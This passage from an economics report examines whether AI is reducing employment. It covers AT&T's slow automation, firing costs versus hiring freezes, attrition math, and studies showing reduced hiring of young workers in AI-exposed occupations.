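| By machine | By machine | $0.65 |

Automating only call switching raises the cost of the activity, but automating everything cuts that cost by almost a quarter. The firm therefore keeps the work manual until it can pay to automate everything at once.

The rest of the delay had more to do with the size of local markets. The number of possible connections grows roughly with the square of the number of subscribers, and 45,000 subscribers can make more than a billion connections, so operators became very expensive in large cities but remained cheap in small towns. By 1940, 98% of the 50 largest cities had at least partly switched to machines, compared with only 7% of cities outside the top 500. Cities that switched lost nearly half of their operator jobs.

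AT&T was an unusual firm because it was a regulated monopoly. But automating telephone exchanges took similarly long in Britain (1912 to 1976) and Australia (1912 to 1991), where state-owned postal services ran the telephones.

Office workers can use a chatbot to draft an email without any of these changes. The comparison with AT&T fits better when a firm wants AI to take over a central task, such as deciding insurance claims, that other departments, customers and regulators all rely on. In that case, the firm may have to change many things before it saves money.

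### Whether the gains are late or just small

A simpler explanation for the Danish results is that AI saved too little time to matter. In that case, no delayed effect on employment is coming, and the new tasks are a minor side effect. The earlier title of Humlum and Vestergaard's paper, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, fits this explanation better than the current title does.

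Part of AT&T's delay had the same cause. When the company tested automatic equipment in the early 1900s, it found no significant savings over manual switching, and it took more than a decade for machines to match operators on speed and errors. Until then, AT&T had little to gain from reorganizing.

If AI saved 1.4% of all hours and employers cut jobs to match, employment would fall by 1.4%. That is below the 2% limit in the Danish study, so the study could easily miss it. Its average result is therefore compatible with a delay, with tiny gains, and even with a small effect on jobs that has already happened.

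The heaviest users are a better test. Saving an hour a day frees an eighth of a normal working day, and if a large group of workers really became that much more productive, we would expect their pay to change at least somewhat. Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that workers might accept the same pay because AI makes their work easier or more pleasant, or that they might overestimate how much time they save, as the developers in METR's trial did. Executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed also reported very small productivity gains. But many firms were still training staff and working out how to use AI, and the J-curve predicts weak results during that phase.

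Even if the gains are real, job losses may never follow. If customers want more or better work, firms can keep using the saved time to provide it indefinitely, and what looks like a delay in job losses is permanent. The table shows what each explanation predicts for firms that use AI, compared with similar firms that don't.

| Explanation | Output per hour | Number of workers |
|---|---|---|
| AI saves too little time to matter | No change | No change |
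| Saved time goes into work of little value | No change | No change until managers notice |
| Gains are real and job losses come later | Rises | No change at first, then falls |
| Gains are real and customers buy more | Rises | No change, or rises |

The most useful evidence would be output per hour at the firms that use AI. The Danish registers contain company accounts, but these ran only to 2022 when Humlum and Vestergaard did their study, so they couldn't check whether sales rose at the workplaces that encouraged AI. Accounts for 2023 to 2026 would show this. If sales per hour have grown faster at those workplaces than at similar ones, and faster than before ChatGPT, AI has probably saved a meaningful amount of time.

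If AI's effects on employment are only delayed, they should appear first among the firms and workers that adopted it early, and the gap between early and later adopters should grow each year. People who were already using chatbots in 2023 showed no such gap by December 2024. Payroll records for 2025 and 2026 would be a much stronger test, because they would cover a period when models are better and employers have had more time to reorganize.

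If output per hour stays flat, researchers can't tell from company accounts whether AI saved little time or people spent the saved time on low-value work. The difference matters for jobs because managers can cut staff who do low-value work but can't cut hours that AI never saved. To tell which happened, researchers would have to time ordinary office tasks with and without AI, as METR did with software developers, and record what people do with any time saved.

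## Why firms cut hiring before they cut staff

When AI saves many workers a little time each, a firm can more easily turn those savings into a smaller payroll when someone resigns. The manager can leave the job unfilled, and colleagues with spare time can cover the work if they can learn it. If a fifth of its staff leave each year, a firm with 100 workers can cut five jobs this way in about three months. Economists call this adjusting on the hiring margin, meaning the firm changes how many people it hires and dismisses nobody.

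### What a layoff costs

A layoff costs money before it saves any. The employer may owe severance pay, managers spend weeks planning it, and US firms can face a higher unemployment insurance tax when former staff claim benefits. The colleagues who stay may start looking elsewhere, and those with the best offers leave first. The firm also loses what the dismissed workers knew about its customers and systems, and has to recruit and train replacements if it cut too many people. Leaving a vacancy unfilled avoids these problems. Some work may not get done, but AI can reduce the shortfall if it can help with that work.

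Firms pay firing costs when they dismiss a worker but not when they leave a vacancy unfilled, so there is a range of AI prices at which a firm stops hiring but keeps its staff. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (Fofanah, 2026) simulates a labor market in which firms dismiss a worker if using AI would save more in wages over the next 12 periods than the firing costs. If a worker earns 1 per period and firing costs 2, AI has to save more than 2/12 per period, so it must cost less than about 83% of the wage. If the job is vacant, AI only has to be cheaper than the next applicant. At prices between about 83% and 100% of the wage, the firm gives its vacancies to AI and keeps everyone it already employs.

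Uncertainty about what AI can do makes firms even more cautious. Suppose a worker costs $60,000 a year and an AI system that might be able to do the job costs $40,000. Dismissing the worker costs $20,000, and recruiting and training a replacement costs $30,000. Within a year, the firm will know whether the AI is good enough.

If the firm dismisses the worker now and the AI works, the first year's saving of $20,000 covers the cost of the dismissal. If the AI fails, the firm saves nothing and has spent $50,000 on firing one person and hiring another. If the firm waits and the AI works, it pays $20,000 for the dismissal a year later and has saved nothing in the meantime. If it waits and the AI fails, it loses nothing. At even odds, dismissing now costs $25,000 on average over the year and waiting costs $10,000. The firm should dismiss the worker now only if it is at least 71% sure that the AI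 will work.

If the worker quits instead, the firm can reasonably try the AI even if it has only a small chance of working. If it works, the firm saves $20,000 and pays no dismissal costs. If it fails, the firm recruits someone for the $30,000 it would have spent anyway, and has lost only a year of properly done work.

New models arrive every few months, so a firm that waits before dismissing staff also learns which jobs the next model can do. The same uncertainty discourages hiring, because the firm may later have to pay to dismiss anyone it hires. A firm may therefore stop recruiting for jobs that AI can't do yet but might be able to do soon.

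### How fast attrition shrinks a workforce

Attrition is the loss of staff through quits, retirements and other departures that the employer didn't start. If a share *s* of the staff leaves each year and the firm hires nobody, the time it takes to cut the workforce by a share *d* is:

years = −ln(1 − *d*) / *s*

Here ln is the natural logarithm, used because the number of leavers falls as the workforce shrinks. A 15% cut takes about 10 months if attrition is 20% a year, and two years if it is 8%. Quits in the United States in 2025 equaled roughly a quarter of payroll employment, so 20% is not unusual. But that average combines restaurants, where staff leave often, with offices where people stay for decades.

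Few firms need to stop hiring altogether. The table shows what a firm with 100 workers that normally replaces everyone who leaves does in the first year if it needs less labor.

| Fall in the need for labor | Attrition of 20% a year | Attrition of 8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 hires | 8 hires |
| 2% | 18 hires | 6 hires |
| 5% | 15 hires | 3 hires |
| 10% | 10 hires | No hires, 2 layoffs |
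| 25% | No hires, 5 layoffs | No hires, 17 layoffs |

Firms start laying people off once their need for labor falls faster than people leave. Until then, the whole adjustment falls on job seekers. At the firm with low turnover, a 5% fall in the need for labor cuts hiring by more than 60%, while existing staff keep their jobs.

A fall in hiring takes years to show up fully in employment. Suppose all the firms in an industry with 20% annual attrition permanently hire 10% fewer people. Employment is down 1.8% after one year and 6.3% after five, and eventually falls by 10%. With 8% attrition, it is down 0.8% after one year and 3.3% after five. Even in the industry with higher turnover, total employment would show less than a fifth of the eventual effect after the first year.

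The formula also assumes that any worker can take over any other's job. Suppose AI takes over the work of 20 of the 100 workers. With 20% attrition and no hiring, 20 people leave within about 13 months. If departures are spread evenly, only four of them come from the 20 whose work AI took over, and the other 16 leave jobs the firm still needs to fill. Unless the firm can retrain the remaining surplus staff for those jobs, it has to keep hiring for them and either keep the surplus staff for years or dismiss people. Attrition is therefore easiest to use in large departments where many people do similar work, such as call centers.

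### Fewer openings, fewer quits

People mostly quit when they have another job to go to. If many firms cut hiring at once, fewer workers get offers, so fewer quit. That in turn leaves fewer vacancies for others to fill. In the US in 2025, quits fell almost as much as hires, which fits this pattern.

When many firms freeze hiring at once, attrition falls, which can push some of them into layoffs. If attrition falls from 20% to 15% a year, a firm that relies on it takes 13 months instead of 10 to cut its staff by 15%. A firm that needs 18% less labor each year could have avoided layoffs at the old rate, but now has to dismiss about 3% of its staff a year.

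Retirements continue in any job market, which limits the feedback, and employers can speed up departures by paying people to leave. These buyouts are hard to classify as either attrition or layoffs. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas includes voluntary buyouts in its count of job cuts announced by US employers.

### Evidence on hires and departures

If firms are using AI to shrink through attrition, hiring should have fallen in exposed jobs without a rise in departures. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, looked for this pattern in the Quarterly Workforce Indicators, which are US records of hires and separations by industry and state. They compared workers aged 22 to 24 with workers aged 35 to 44, in the fifth of industries most exposed to AI and in all others. By late 2025, employment of the younger workers in exposed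 industries had fallen about 16% relative to the comparison groups.

Whether fewer hires or more departures explain most of the loss depends on how researchers count them. Someone who starts in January and leaves in February can count as one hire and one departure, or as neither, because they weren't on the payroll at the start or end of the quarter. Net employment is the same either way. When Meng and Chen count everyone, departures account for about 80% of the net outflow. When they leave out people who came and went within a quarter, hires account for about 60%. The narrower count is more useful for judging whether firms are closing off lasting jobs. Even so, departures still account for a sizable share, and the records don't separate quits from dismissals.

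The evidence is clearer when older workers are excluded. Following the method of an earlier study by the economist Lee Tucker, Meng and Chen compared young workers in exposed industries with young workers elsewhere, from 2022 to early 2025. Hires that lasted to the end of the quarter fell by about 18% and departures from continuing jobs by about 15%. Much of both declines reflects a smaller workforce. Per worker employed, hiring was 6% lower and the departure rate had hardly changed. Firms shrinking through attrition would produce this pattern. A French study they cite also found that both hiring and contract terminations had fallen for young people in highly exposed jobs.

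None of this shows that AI was the cause. Meng and Chen found gaps of about the same size after the 2001 and 2008–2009 recessions, long before generative AI.

Dominski, Boes and Lee (2026), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, used a different test based on unemployment. The Current Population Survey, a monthly survey of US households, assigns unemployed people to the occupation of their last job. A layoff therefore raises unemployment in the worker's former occupation, while people who were never hired into that occupation aren't counted there. Between early 2023 and early 2026, the number of workers under 30 fell by about 8% for every 12-point increase in an occupation's AI exposure on a 100-point scale. Unemployment among young people from these occupations did not rise.

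Dominski and colleagues also tracked the same people from month to month. In more exposed occupations, monthly entries fell by about 0.5 per 100 young workers and exits by 0.2, but the sample was small and both changes could be due to chance. The drop in entries was clearer among young people without a degree, at 1.45 per 100 workers. Among college graduates, however, unemployment rose by about half a percentage point. Some of them must have lost or left jobs in these occupations, so employment did not adjust only through hiring.

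Studies that observe which firms use AI are closer to the employer's decision than comparisons of industries, but their results are mixed. Seyed Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger compared US firms using résumés and job postings, and found that junior hiring slowed at those that adopted generative AI. Meng and Chen, however, also cite a study in which firms that adopted Copilot, a coding assistant, hired more entry-level software engineers, and the Danish payroll records showed no extra decline at workplaces that encouraged AI. SIEPR cites Federal Reserve research that found no negative effect of AI adoption on the number of jobs firms advertise. Growing firms may also be the most likely to adopt AI, which would hide some of its effect on hiring.

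Employers' plans point toward less hiring. For *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, Rost and Stephany (2026) asked managers at 1,435 German firms in mid-2026 how they expected AI to affect their hiring over the next two years.

| Expected effect of AI on hiring | Entry-level staff | Experienced staff |
|---|---|---|
| Less hiring | 31.3% | 24.9% |
| No effect | 63% | 65% |
| More hiring | 5.5% | 10.1% |

Managers expected to cut hiring of both beginners and experienced people, with deeper cuts for beginners, although Rost and Stephany had predicted that they would expect to increase hiring of experienced people to supervise the AI. In an experiment within the survey, half the managers were asked to imagine needing more capacity for standardized tasks, and the other half for tasks that call for judgment. Managers were half a point less willing, on a five-point scale, to use AI instead of hiring a beginner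 when the work needed judgment. Firms seem to be reacting more to the tasks beginners do than to their age or lack of experience.

These are expectations, and only about one in eight of the firms that received the questionnaire answered it. The survey asked about hiring but not dismissals, so it can't show whether managers prefer to hire less or to dismiss staff. Human resources executives cited by SIEPR do compare the two, and they see AI's effects more in avoided hiring and merged roles than in layoffs.

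The largest estimate of jobs lost this way comes from the Burning Glass Institute, a labor market research group, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo. They estimate that the United States has about 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if growth had continued at its 2005–2019 pace, and they attribute the gap to hires that employers never made (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*).

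White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, or roughly 0.6% a year. If 8% of these workers leave their jobs each year, firms could cause this decline by replacing only about 92% of them, without increasing layoffs.

The figure of 1.5 million missing jobs is less certain, because it assumes that white-collar employment would have kept growing at its pre-2019 rate. The gap is 4.5% of the expected number of jobs. If annual growth would have been 0.6 percentage points lower after 2019 anyway, for example because the workforce was aging, the gap would almost disappear. The researchers mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as other possible causes. Both would also have reduced hiring first, since the cost of a layoff doesn't depend on why a firm needs fewer people.

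### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

*Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 layoffs that US companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, compared with the roughly 1.8 million people US employers lay off or discharge each month. The count covers only announced layoffs, so it leaves out hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave.

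Challenger's monthly count of job cuts that employers attribute to AI fell from a record 38,579 in May 2026 to 1,265 in October, then rose to 20,992 in November, when AI accounted for 28% of all announced cuts. The November figure comes from Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026). The swings mostly reflect when a few large employers announced their plans, rather than changes in what AI can do, so one month's count is weak evidence of the trend.

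An announced cut is also a plan, and it may not involve any layoffs. In November, Procter & Gamble announced that it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030, citing AI as one of the reasons. If the company didn't replace people who left, attrition of 6% to 9% a year over four years would be enough to reach that target without dismissing anyone. Such announcements can be counted as job cuts even if no one is laid off.

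Employers' stated reasons for job cuts are doubtful too. Through November 2026, employers cited AI for 142,393 cuts, about 88,000 more than in the same months of 2025. Technology companies did most of the citing for much of the year, but their total announced cuts rose by only about 25,000, from 153,536 to 178,450, according to Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*. Companies would probably have made some of the cuts now attributed to AI anyway, and would have explained them differently a year earlier. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has accused technology companies of "AI-washing" their layoffs, though as a seller of AI he has reason to play down its effect on jobs.

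A company may also do the opposite, dismissing people because of AI but calling it restructuring to avoid bad publicity. Nobody checks either explanation. Census Bureau data are a better guide to how common AI-related changes in employment are, because they also cover firms that made no announcement. According to SIEPR, only 5% of firms reported that AI had changed their employment, and as many reported gains as losses.

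In June 2026, Goldman used its own model to estimate that AI was reducing employment in affected industries by about 11,000 jobs a month, roughly twice the monthly average of AI layoffs it had counted since 2023. The difference might be hiring that never happened. But employers in Challenger's count cited AI for an average of about 13,000 cuts a month in 2026, which is too close to Goldman's estimate to support that conclusion for this year.

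### When layoffs come first

Firms' preference for cutting hiring over cutting staff depends on how much they would save by dismissing people. In Fofanah's simulation, 300 people look for work at 25 firms, which hire the cheapest adequate applicant, and AI systems later start applying for the same jobs. When AI costs 70% of a human wage, 12.2 fewer people end up employed than without AI. Fofanah then ran the simulation with firing costs so high that no firm dismissed anyone, and employment still fell by 5.0 because firms hired fewer people. The other 7.2 job losses were due to layoffs.

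| Cost of AI, as a share of the wage | Dismissals | Fall in human employment |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 22 | 12 |
| 80% | 22 | 21 |
| 90% | 0 | 22 |
| 100% | 0 | 28 |

In the simulation, dismissals exceed the number of jobs lost to layoffs because most dismissed workers find another job. Firms stop dismissing workers when AI costs 90% of the wage, because the saving no longer covers the cost of firing. Employment falls more when AI is expensive, because cheap AI lets firms cut prices and expand, and some of the new positions go to people. Expensive AI still takes openings from human applicants, since it applies for jobs more often and never turns one down, but firms don't grow.

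At 70% of the wage, layoffs outweigh lost hiring if the price elasticity of demand is 2. At 1.5, where firms gain fewer customers from lower prices, reduced hiring accounts for 13.0 lost jobs and layoffs for 8.6.

The simulation also leaves out two main reasons for firms to wait. Its firms know how capable each AI system is, so they have nothing to learn by waiting. AI also enters the market abruptly, leaving no time for attrition to absorb the change, and unemployment jumps by about 8 percentage points in the first period. Wages are fixed, and Fofanah presents the numbers as an illustration of a mechanism, not a forecast.

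The model does capture a limit to the hiring-first phase. With the firing costs it assumes, firms avoid layoffs only while AI costs more than about 83% of a wage, and a chatbot subscription already costs a tiny fraction of that. If price were the only obstacle, layoffs would have started long ago. Employers have kept their staff mainly because AI can't yet do whole jobs reliably, or because they aren't sure that it can. If AI agents prove they can do whole jobs reliably in an occupation, employers there will save a lot from the first day by dismissing people, and may have little reason to wait for attrition. A downturn would add to the pressure, since firms have historically delayed automation layoffs until recessions, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*.

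## What has happened to young workers since 2022

If firms adjust by hiring less, AI's effect should appear first among people looking for their first job. Since late 2022, employment of young Americans in the occupations most exposed to AI has fallen, while employment of their older colleagues has grown. Economists disagree about how large this gap is nationally and how much of it AI has caused.

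### The Stanford payroll study

The best-known evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen 2025, revised August 2026). The paper uses payroll records through June 2026 from ADP, which runs payroll for employers of more than 26 million US workers. Its sample follows the same firms every month from January 2021, so the results don't change when ADP gains or loses a client. These firms employ between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers.

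Brynjolfsson and colleagues sorted occupations into five groups by AI exposure, using ratings from Eloundou's team. They compared employment in June 2026 with November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. Employment grew by about 6% across the whole sample and by about 4% in the most exposed group, so they found no sign of widespread job losses.

Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI, which include software developers and customer service staff, and rose by about 10% in the other three. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10%.

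If young people's employment in exposed occupations had also grown by 10%, these occupations would have 110 young workers for every 100 they had in November 2022. They have 89, or 19% fewer, which is the study's headline figure.

Total employment of young people in the sample fell by only about 2% between November 2022 and June 2026. For every 100 workers aged 22 to 25 in November 2022, about 57 were in the two most exposed groups of occupations and 43 were in other occupations. By June 2026, there were about 51 in the exposed groups and 47 in the others. The gap between exposed and other occupations therefore doesn't mean that a fifth of young workers in the exposed ones lost their jobs. If someone who would have joined a call center becomes a home health aide instead, exposed employment shrinks and other employment grows, so the gap widens even though that person has a job.

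The gap is also hard to see in total employment because the group is small. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4% of the sample in November 2022, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. The entire shortfall is about 0.9% of the sample's employment that month.

Young women are more likely than young men to work in occupations exposed to AI (65% versus about 51%). Since ChatGPT came out, their employment in the most exposed group of occupations has shrunk by 4.5% a year, compared with 2.5% for young men. But over the past year young women's employment also fell by 3.6% in the least exposed group, so something other than AI must be holding back their employment too.

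### How the 13%, 16% and 19% figures differ

The first version of the study, in August 2025, reported a 13% decline, and a later one with data through September 2025 reported 16%. Those two figures came from a different calculation than the 19% figure, so the three don't show a steady acceleration. The earlier calculation compared exposed and less exposed jobs at the same firm in the same month. It therefore excludes slowdowns that affect both groups, such as when a firm loses a large customer and hires less for every kind of job.

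The 19% gap is a plain comparison of headcounts. By the same measure, the gap was already 15% in July 2025, so it grew by four percentage points in eleven months.

The within-firm estimates have become less stable. About 30% of the sample had no job title, and the revised study fills in many of the missing occupations from workers' own job histories. It also improves the matching of ADP's occupation codes to exposure ratings. The table shows how these changes affected the estimates for workers aged 22 to 25 when the rules for which firms to include stay the same. Estimates are in log points, which are close to percentages.

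| Occupations | August 2025 version | August 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Most exposed fifth | −11.7 | −5.3 |
| Second most exposed fifth | −10.5 | −12.8 |

The new estimate for the most exposed fifth could be due to chance. With looser rules that keep more firms in the sample, the estimates are −6.8 and −11.3, and neither is likely to be due to chance. Within firms, employment of young workers in exposed occupations still seems to have fallen in relative terms, but by less than 19%. Part of the headline gap probably arose because many of these workers were at firms that were hiring less in general.

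### Hiring, pay and the way people use AI

The decline comes from fewer hires, which fits the evidence on hiring and attrition. Since 2022, hiring and departure rates have both fallen for all ages. Among young workers, departure rates fell by a similar or larger amount in the most exposed jobs, so departures can't explain the gap, but hiring rates diverged between more and less exposed jobs. However, one study of California unemployment claims, cited by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among college graduates in exposed jobs.

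Pay has hardly responded. Base salaries grew at similar rates regardless of exposure to AI, and starting pay for young new hires shows no clear link to exposure. Employers may be slow to change salaries even when they need fewer people. Automation can also raise or lower pay, since it may take over the simpler parts of a job and leave work that requires more expertise. The records leave out bonuses, overtime and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed occupations, so some changes in pay may not appear in them.

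The most direct evidence that AI is involved comes from how people use it. The AI company Anthropic publishes data on conversations with its model Claude, separating those in which the user hands over a task from those in which the user works on it with the model. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations on both kinds of use. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 10% more in occupations where the share of handed-over tasks was one standard deviation higher (a typical difference between occupations). The figure was about 4% for ages 26 to 30 and 1% or less for workers over 40. Collaborative use had no clear link with young people's employment, but employment of workers in their forties grew by about 2% more where such use was one standard deviation higher.

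These results fit an explanation based on two kinds of knowledge. New graduates have codified knowledge, the kind found in textbooks and manuals, which AI can reproduce. Experienced workers have more tacit knowledge, which comes from practice, such as knowing when a client is about to leave. Employment of young people did grow more slowly in occupations that rely heavily on codified knowledge. But the most serious problem for the study as a whole is that this link is no longer statistically significant after adjusting for the share of workers in each occupation who have degrees.

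### Interest rates, the pandemic boom and remote work

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) present their results as descriptive patterns, not estimates of AI's effect, in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a summary of the revised study. Many other things changed for office workers in the same years. The table compares employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds in the fifths of occupations most and least exposed to AI, and shows how far the gap shrinks when they adjust for some of these changes.

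| Adjusted for | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 |
| Remote work | 15.2 |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 |
| All three | 8.0 |

Some economists blame interest rates, which began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. Higher rates can make firms postpone hiring, and beginners depend on hiring more than anyone else. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), the Stanford researchers accept that rates affect employment overall but doubt that they explain why beginners did so much worse. Construction and other rate-sensitive occupations mostly have low AI exposure, and the gap kept widening after rates peaked. However, their measure of rate sensitivity uses data from before 2020 and mainly captures effects on industries that make physical goods, so it may understate what higher rates did to software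 companies and banks.

The gap is almost the same without computer occupations and only slightly smaller without technology firms. This weakens the case that it comes from technology companies cutting back after over-hiring during the pandemic, or from a 2022 US tax change that stopped companies from deducting software development costs immediately.

A related objection is that the trend began before ChatGPT. From 2018–2019 to mid-2020, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed. It then started to fall, and Frank and colleagues cite this as evidence that exposed jobs were deteriorating before AI could have affected them. The relative decline since the peak has been about 30 points. The first 13 reversed the pandemic boom, returning the gap roughly to its old level by November 2022, and the other 17 came afterward.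 A simple reversal of the boom would have stopped in late 2022, so the further decline is convincing evidence against that explanation. It doesn't rule out a slower change that has hurt young office workers since 2020 for another reason.

The early declines are still hard to attribute to AI, because few firms could have reorganized their work around a tool that had just come out. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports that with the broadest set of adjustments the declines become statistically significant only in 2024, and that other factors probably drove the earlier ones. AI is therefore a more plausible cause of the recent decline, but it probably can't explain the full 19%.

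Remote work is harder to dismiss as an explanation. It may make employers less willing to take on beginners, and many jobs that people can do from home are also exposed to AI. Lambert and Schindler compared the two explanations using online professional profiles and job ads, and found that the link between AI exposure and junior hiring became much weaker once they accounted for remote work. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the analysis on ADP records, the link with AI grew stronger and the link with remote work shrank. They attribute the difference to the data, but it is not yet clear which data set better represents the job market.

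### Why education matters so much

Adjusting for education halves the gap to 9.1 points, and the remaining gap is only weakly significant. In a second sample, which follows firms from 2021 instead of 2018, the adjustment cuts the gap from 19 points to 6, and a gap of 6 points could be due to chance. Education and AI exposure are hard to separate because occupations with many graduates tend to be exposed to AI. In the least exposed fifth of occupations, none has more than 35% graduates.

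The adjusted figure is better if something unrelated to AI has hurt young graduates. School and university closures, for example, may have left them less prepared for work. But if AI is good at what people learn in college, adjusting for degrees removes part of AI's effect, and the larger, unadjusted figure is better. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the two estimates as the ends of a range.

The study also found that in occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have a degree, young people's employment fell in those most exposed to AI and grew in those least exposed. Problems with graduates' education can't explain that. Where more than 70% have a degree, young people's employment fell overall and exposure made much less difference, as one would expect if graduates faced a broader problem. AI and a broader problem for graduates probably each explain part of the decline.

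### The gap in national data

The ADP sample doesn't represent the whole country. ADP's clients tend to be large firms, and 34% of the young workers in the sample are in professional services, information and finance, compared with 21.5% nationally. The American Community Survey, a large annual survey by the Census Bureau, shows a much smaller gap. Between 2022 and 2024, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 2.2 percentage points behind employment in the least exposed fifth, compared with 13.2 points in the ADP sample. The true figure for the Census Bureau's survey could be zero.

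In professional services, information and finance, the two sources show similar gaps in young people's employment growth between exposed and less exposed occupations, 21.3 points in the survey and 23.1 in the ADP sample. They differ most in education, health care and public administration, where the survey shows young people's employment growing 24.5 points faster in exposed occupations and the ADP sample shows it growing 7.4 points more slowly.

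Part of the difference arises because the Census Bureau changed how it estimates immigration in 2024 and revised the survey's population weights. Without those weights, the survey shows a gap of 4.7 points, still only about a third of ADP's. Young people who couldn't find office jobs at large firms may also have found similar work at hospitals, schools or small businesses outside ADP's sample. The 19% therefore describes large private employers reasonably well, particularly in office industries, but is a poor estimate for the US economy.

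### Firms that use AI and firms that don't

If AI is reducing junior hiring, the decline should be larger at firms that use it. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found that it was no larger at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others. Their study is the most serious evidence against AI as the cause because it measures adoption directly.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that firms choose whether to adopt AI, that researchers measure adoption poorly, and that firms may cut hiring before they start using it. Also, if a firm with AI takes customers from firms without it, its hiring may stay steady while theirs falls, and comparing them would not show the total loss. The Danish records also end in December 2024, at most a year after the declines in the US study became statistically significant.

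US evidence on adopters points the other way. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger studied 62 million workers at 285,000 firms and counted a firm as an adopter if it advertised for people to integrate AI into the business. Junior hiring at these firms slowed sharply from the first quarter of 2023 while senior employment kept growing, according to AI World. But the slowdown began very soon after ChatGPT's release, and the firms already advertising such jobs were probably often technology companies, which were cutting back anyway. Humlum and Vestergaard also question whether job ads show which firms use chatbots.

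ADP doesn't let researchers identify individual firms, so the Stanford team compared states instead. In the states where people use Claude most, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 19%, and the decline was smallest in the states that use it least. But the states that adopted AI early may differ in other ways, such as having more technology companies. The evidence that AI caused the decline therefore still comes mainly from which age groups and occupations lost employment, and much less from what happened at firms that adopted AI.

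### Evidence from other countries

French data resemble the Danish data. In *Generative AI*, a post for the French central bank, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues (2026) report that hires of young people on permanent contracts have fallen more in exposed occupations than in others since the end of 2022. Contract terminations have also fallen. Firms that reported using AI intensively did not differ significantly from others in total employment.

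Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* reports 75,000 fewer permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) reports a 28% fall in junior hiring in office occupations, and a link between how much of a job people do remotely and how easy it is to automate. The effects of AI and remote work may therefore also be hard to separate in France. The drop in permanent contracts may overstate the fall in hiring, since employers who are unsure about AI might offer young people temporary contracts instead.

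The wider European figures give little support for a sudden collapse in opportunities. The ECB (2026) reports that employment of the youngest workers in the euro area has recently been shrinking, but that employment growth among 25- to 29-year-olds has picked up. Unemployment among 25- to 29-year-olds was 9.0% in early 2026, compared with 8.9% three years earlier. These figures don't separate occupations exposed to AI from others, so they could hide a shift like the one in ADP's records. The French Treasury (DG Trésor) also sees an apparent slowdown in young people's employment but concludes that it is too early to determine AI's total effect.

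Statistics Canada found that young people may have more trouble getting a job but that AI is not necessarily the reason, according to CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026).

Other Canadian researchers see possible signs of an effect. The Bank of Canada's *Les premiers signes d'un ajustement du marché du travail canadien à l'IA* finds little evidence of a large impact but some indications that people in the most exposed occupations have a harder time finding work. The Institut du Québec (2026) reports job losses among young IT workers since ChatGPT's release but could not attribute them to AI.

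*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2026) cites several studies in which junior workers fared worse in occupations more exposed to AI, including a 2025 study of Britain by Klein Teeselink.

In a March 2026 study, Anthropic economists Massenkoff and McCrory found no systematic rise in unemployment among workers in occupations exposed to AI, but the rate at which people aged 22 to 25 entered those occupations had fallen by about 14%, according to the summary *AI Slows Youth Hiring Without Increasing Overall Unemployment* (2026). Both can be true because someone who never gets a first job in software isn't counted as an unemployed programmer.

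### Fewer experienced workers later

A firm that hires fewer beginners saves money at once, but the shortage of experienced staff comes years later. People aged 22 to 25 in 2026 will be 32 to 35 in 2036. If the 19% gap persists and nobody joins later in their career, the firms in the ADP sample will have 19% fewer workers of that age in exposed occupations than they would otherwise have had. The firms could recruit people from other fields, but would have to train them at an age when they expect higher pay. A firm that trains beginners now also risks losing them to competitors that didn't, which gives each firm a reason to leave the training to others.

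Ide models another harm that arises even if the number of entry-level jobs stays the same. In the model, people work for one period as novices and the next as experts. Novices do routine tasks for an expert and learn the expert's tacit knowledge by working alongside them, so they become equally skilled. The best experts can train several novices at once, which spreads their methods and makes the economy grow.

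Suppose there are 100 novices, and each of the 25 best experts employs four of them. Machines then take over enough routine work that each expert needs only three. The other 25 novices go to work for less skilled experts, who couldn't profitably hire anyone before. Output rises at once, because the machines are more productive than the novices they replace and more experts are at work. But in the next generation, only 75 people have learned from the best. If the best experts have a skill of 10 and the others a skill of 6, the new experts' average skill is 9 instead of 10.

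Novices would want to keep the better training because it raises their future earnings. But they have no savings, and no bank will lend against knowledge that it can't repossess. They can accept lower pay to work for a top expert, but not less than zero. Their work is all they have to offer in exchange for training, and automation reduces the need for that work. The top experts have no reason to consider what the lost positions would have been worth to future generations, so automation can leave society worse off overall.

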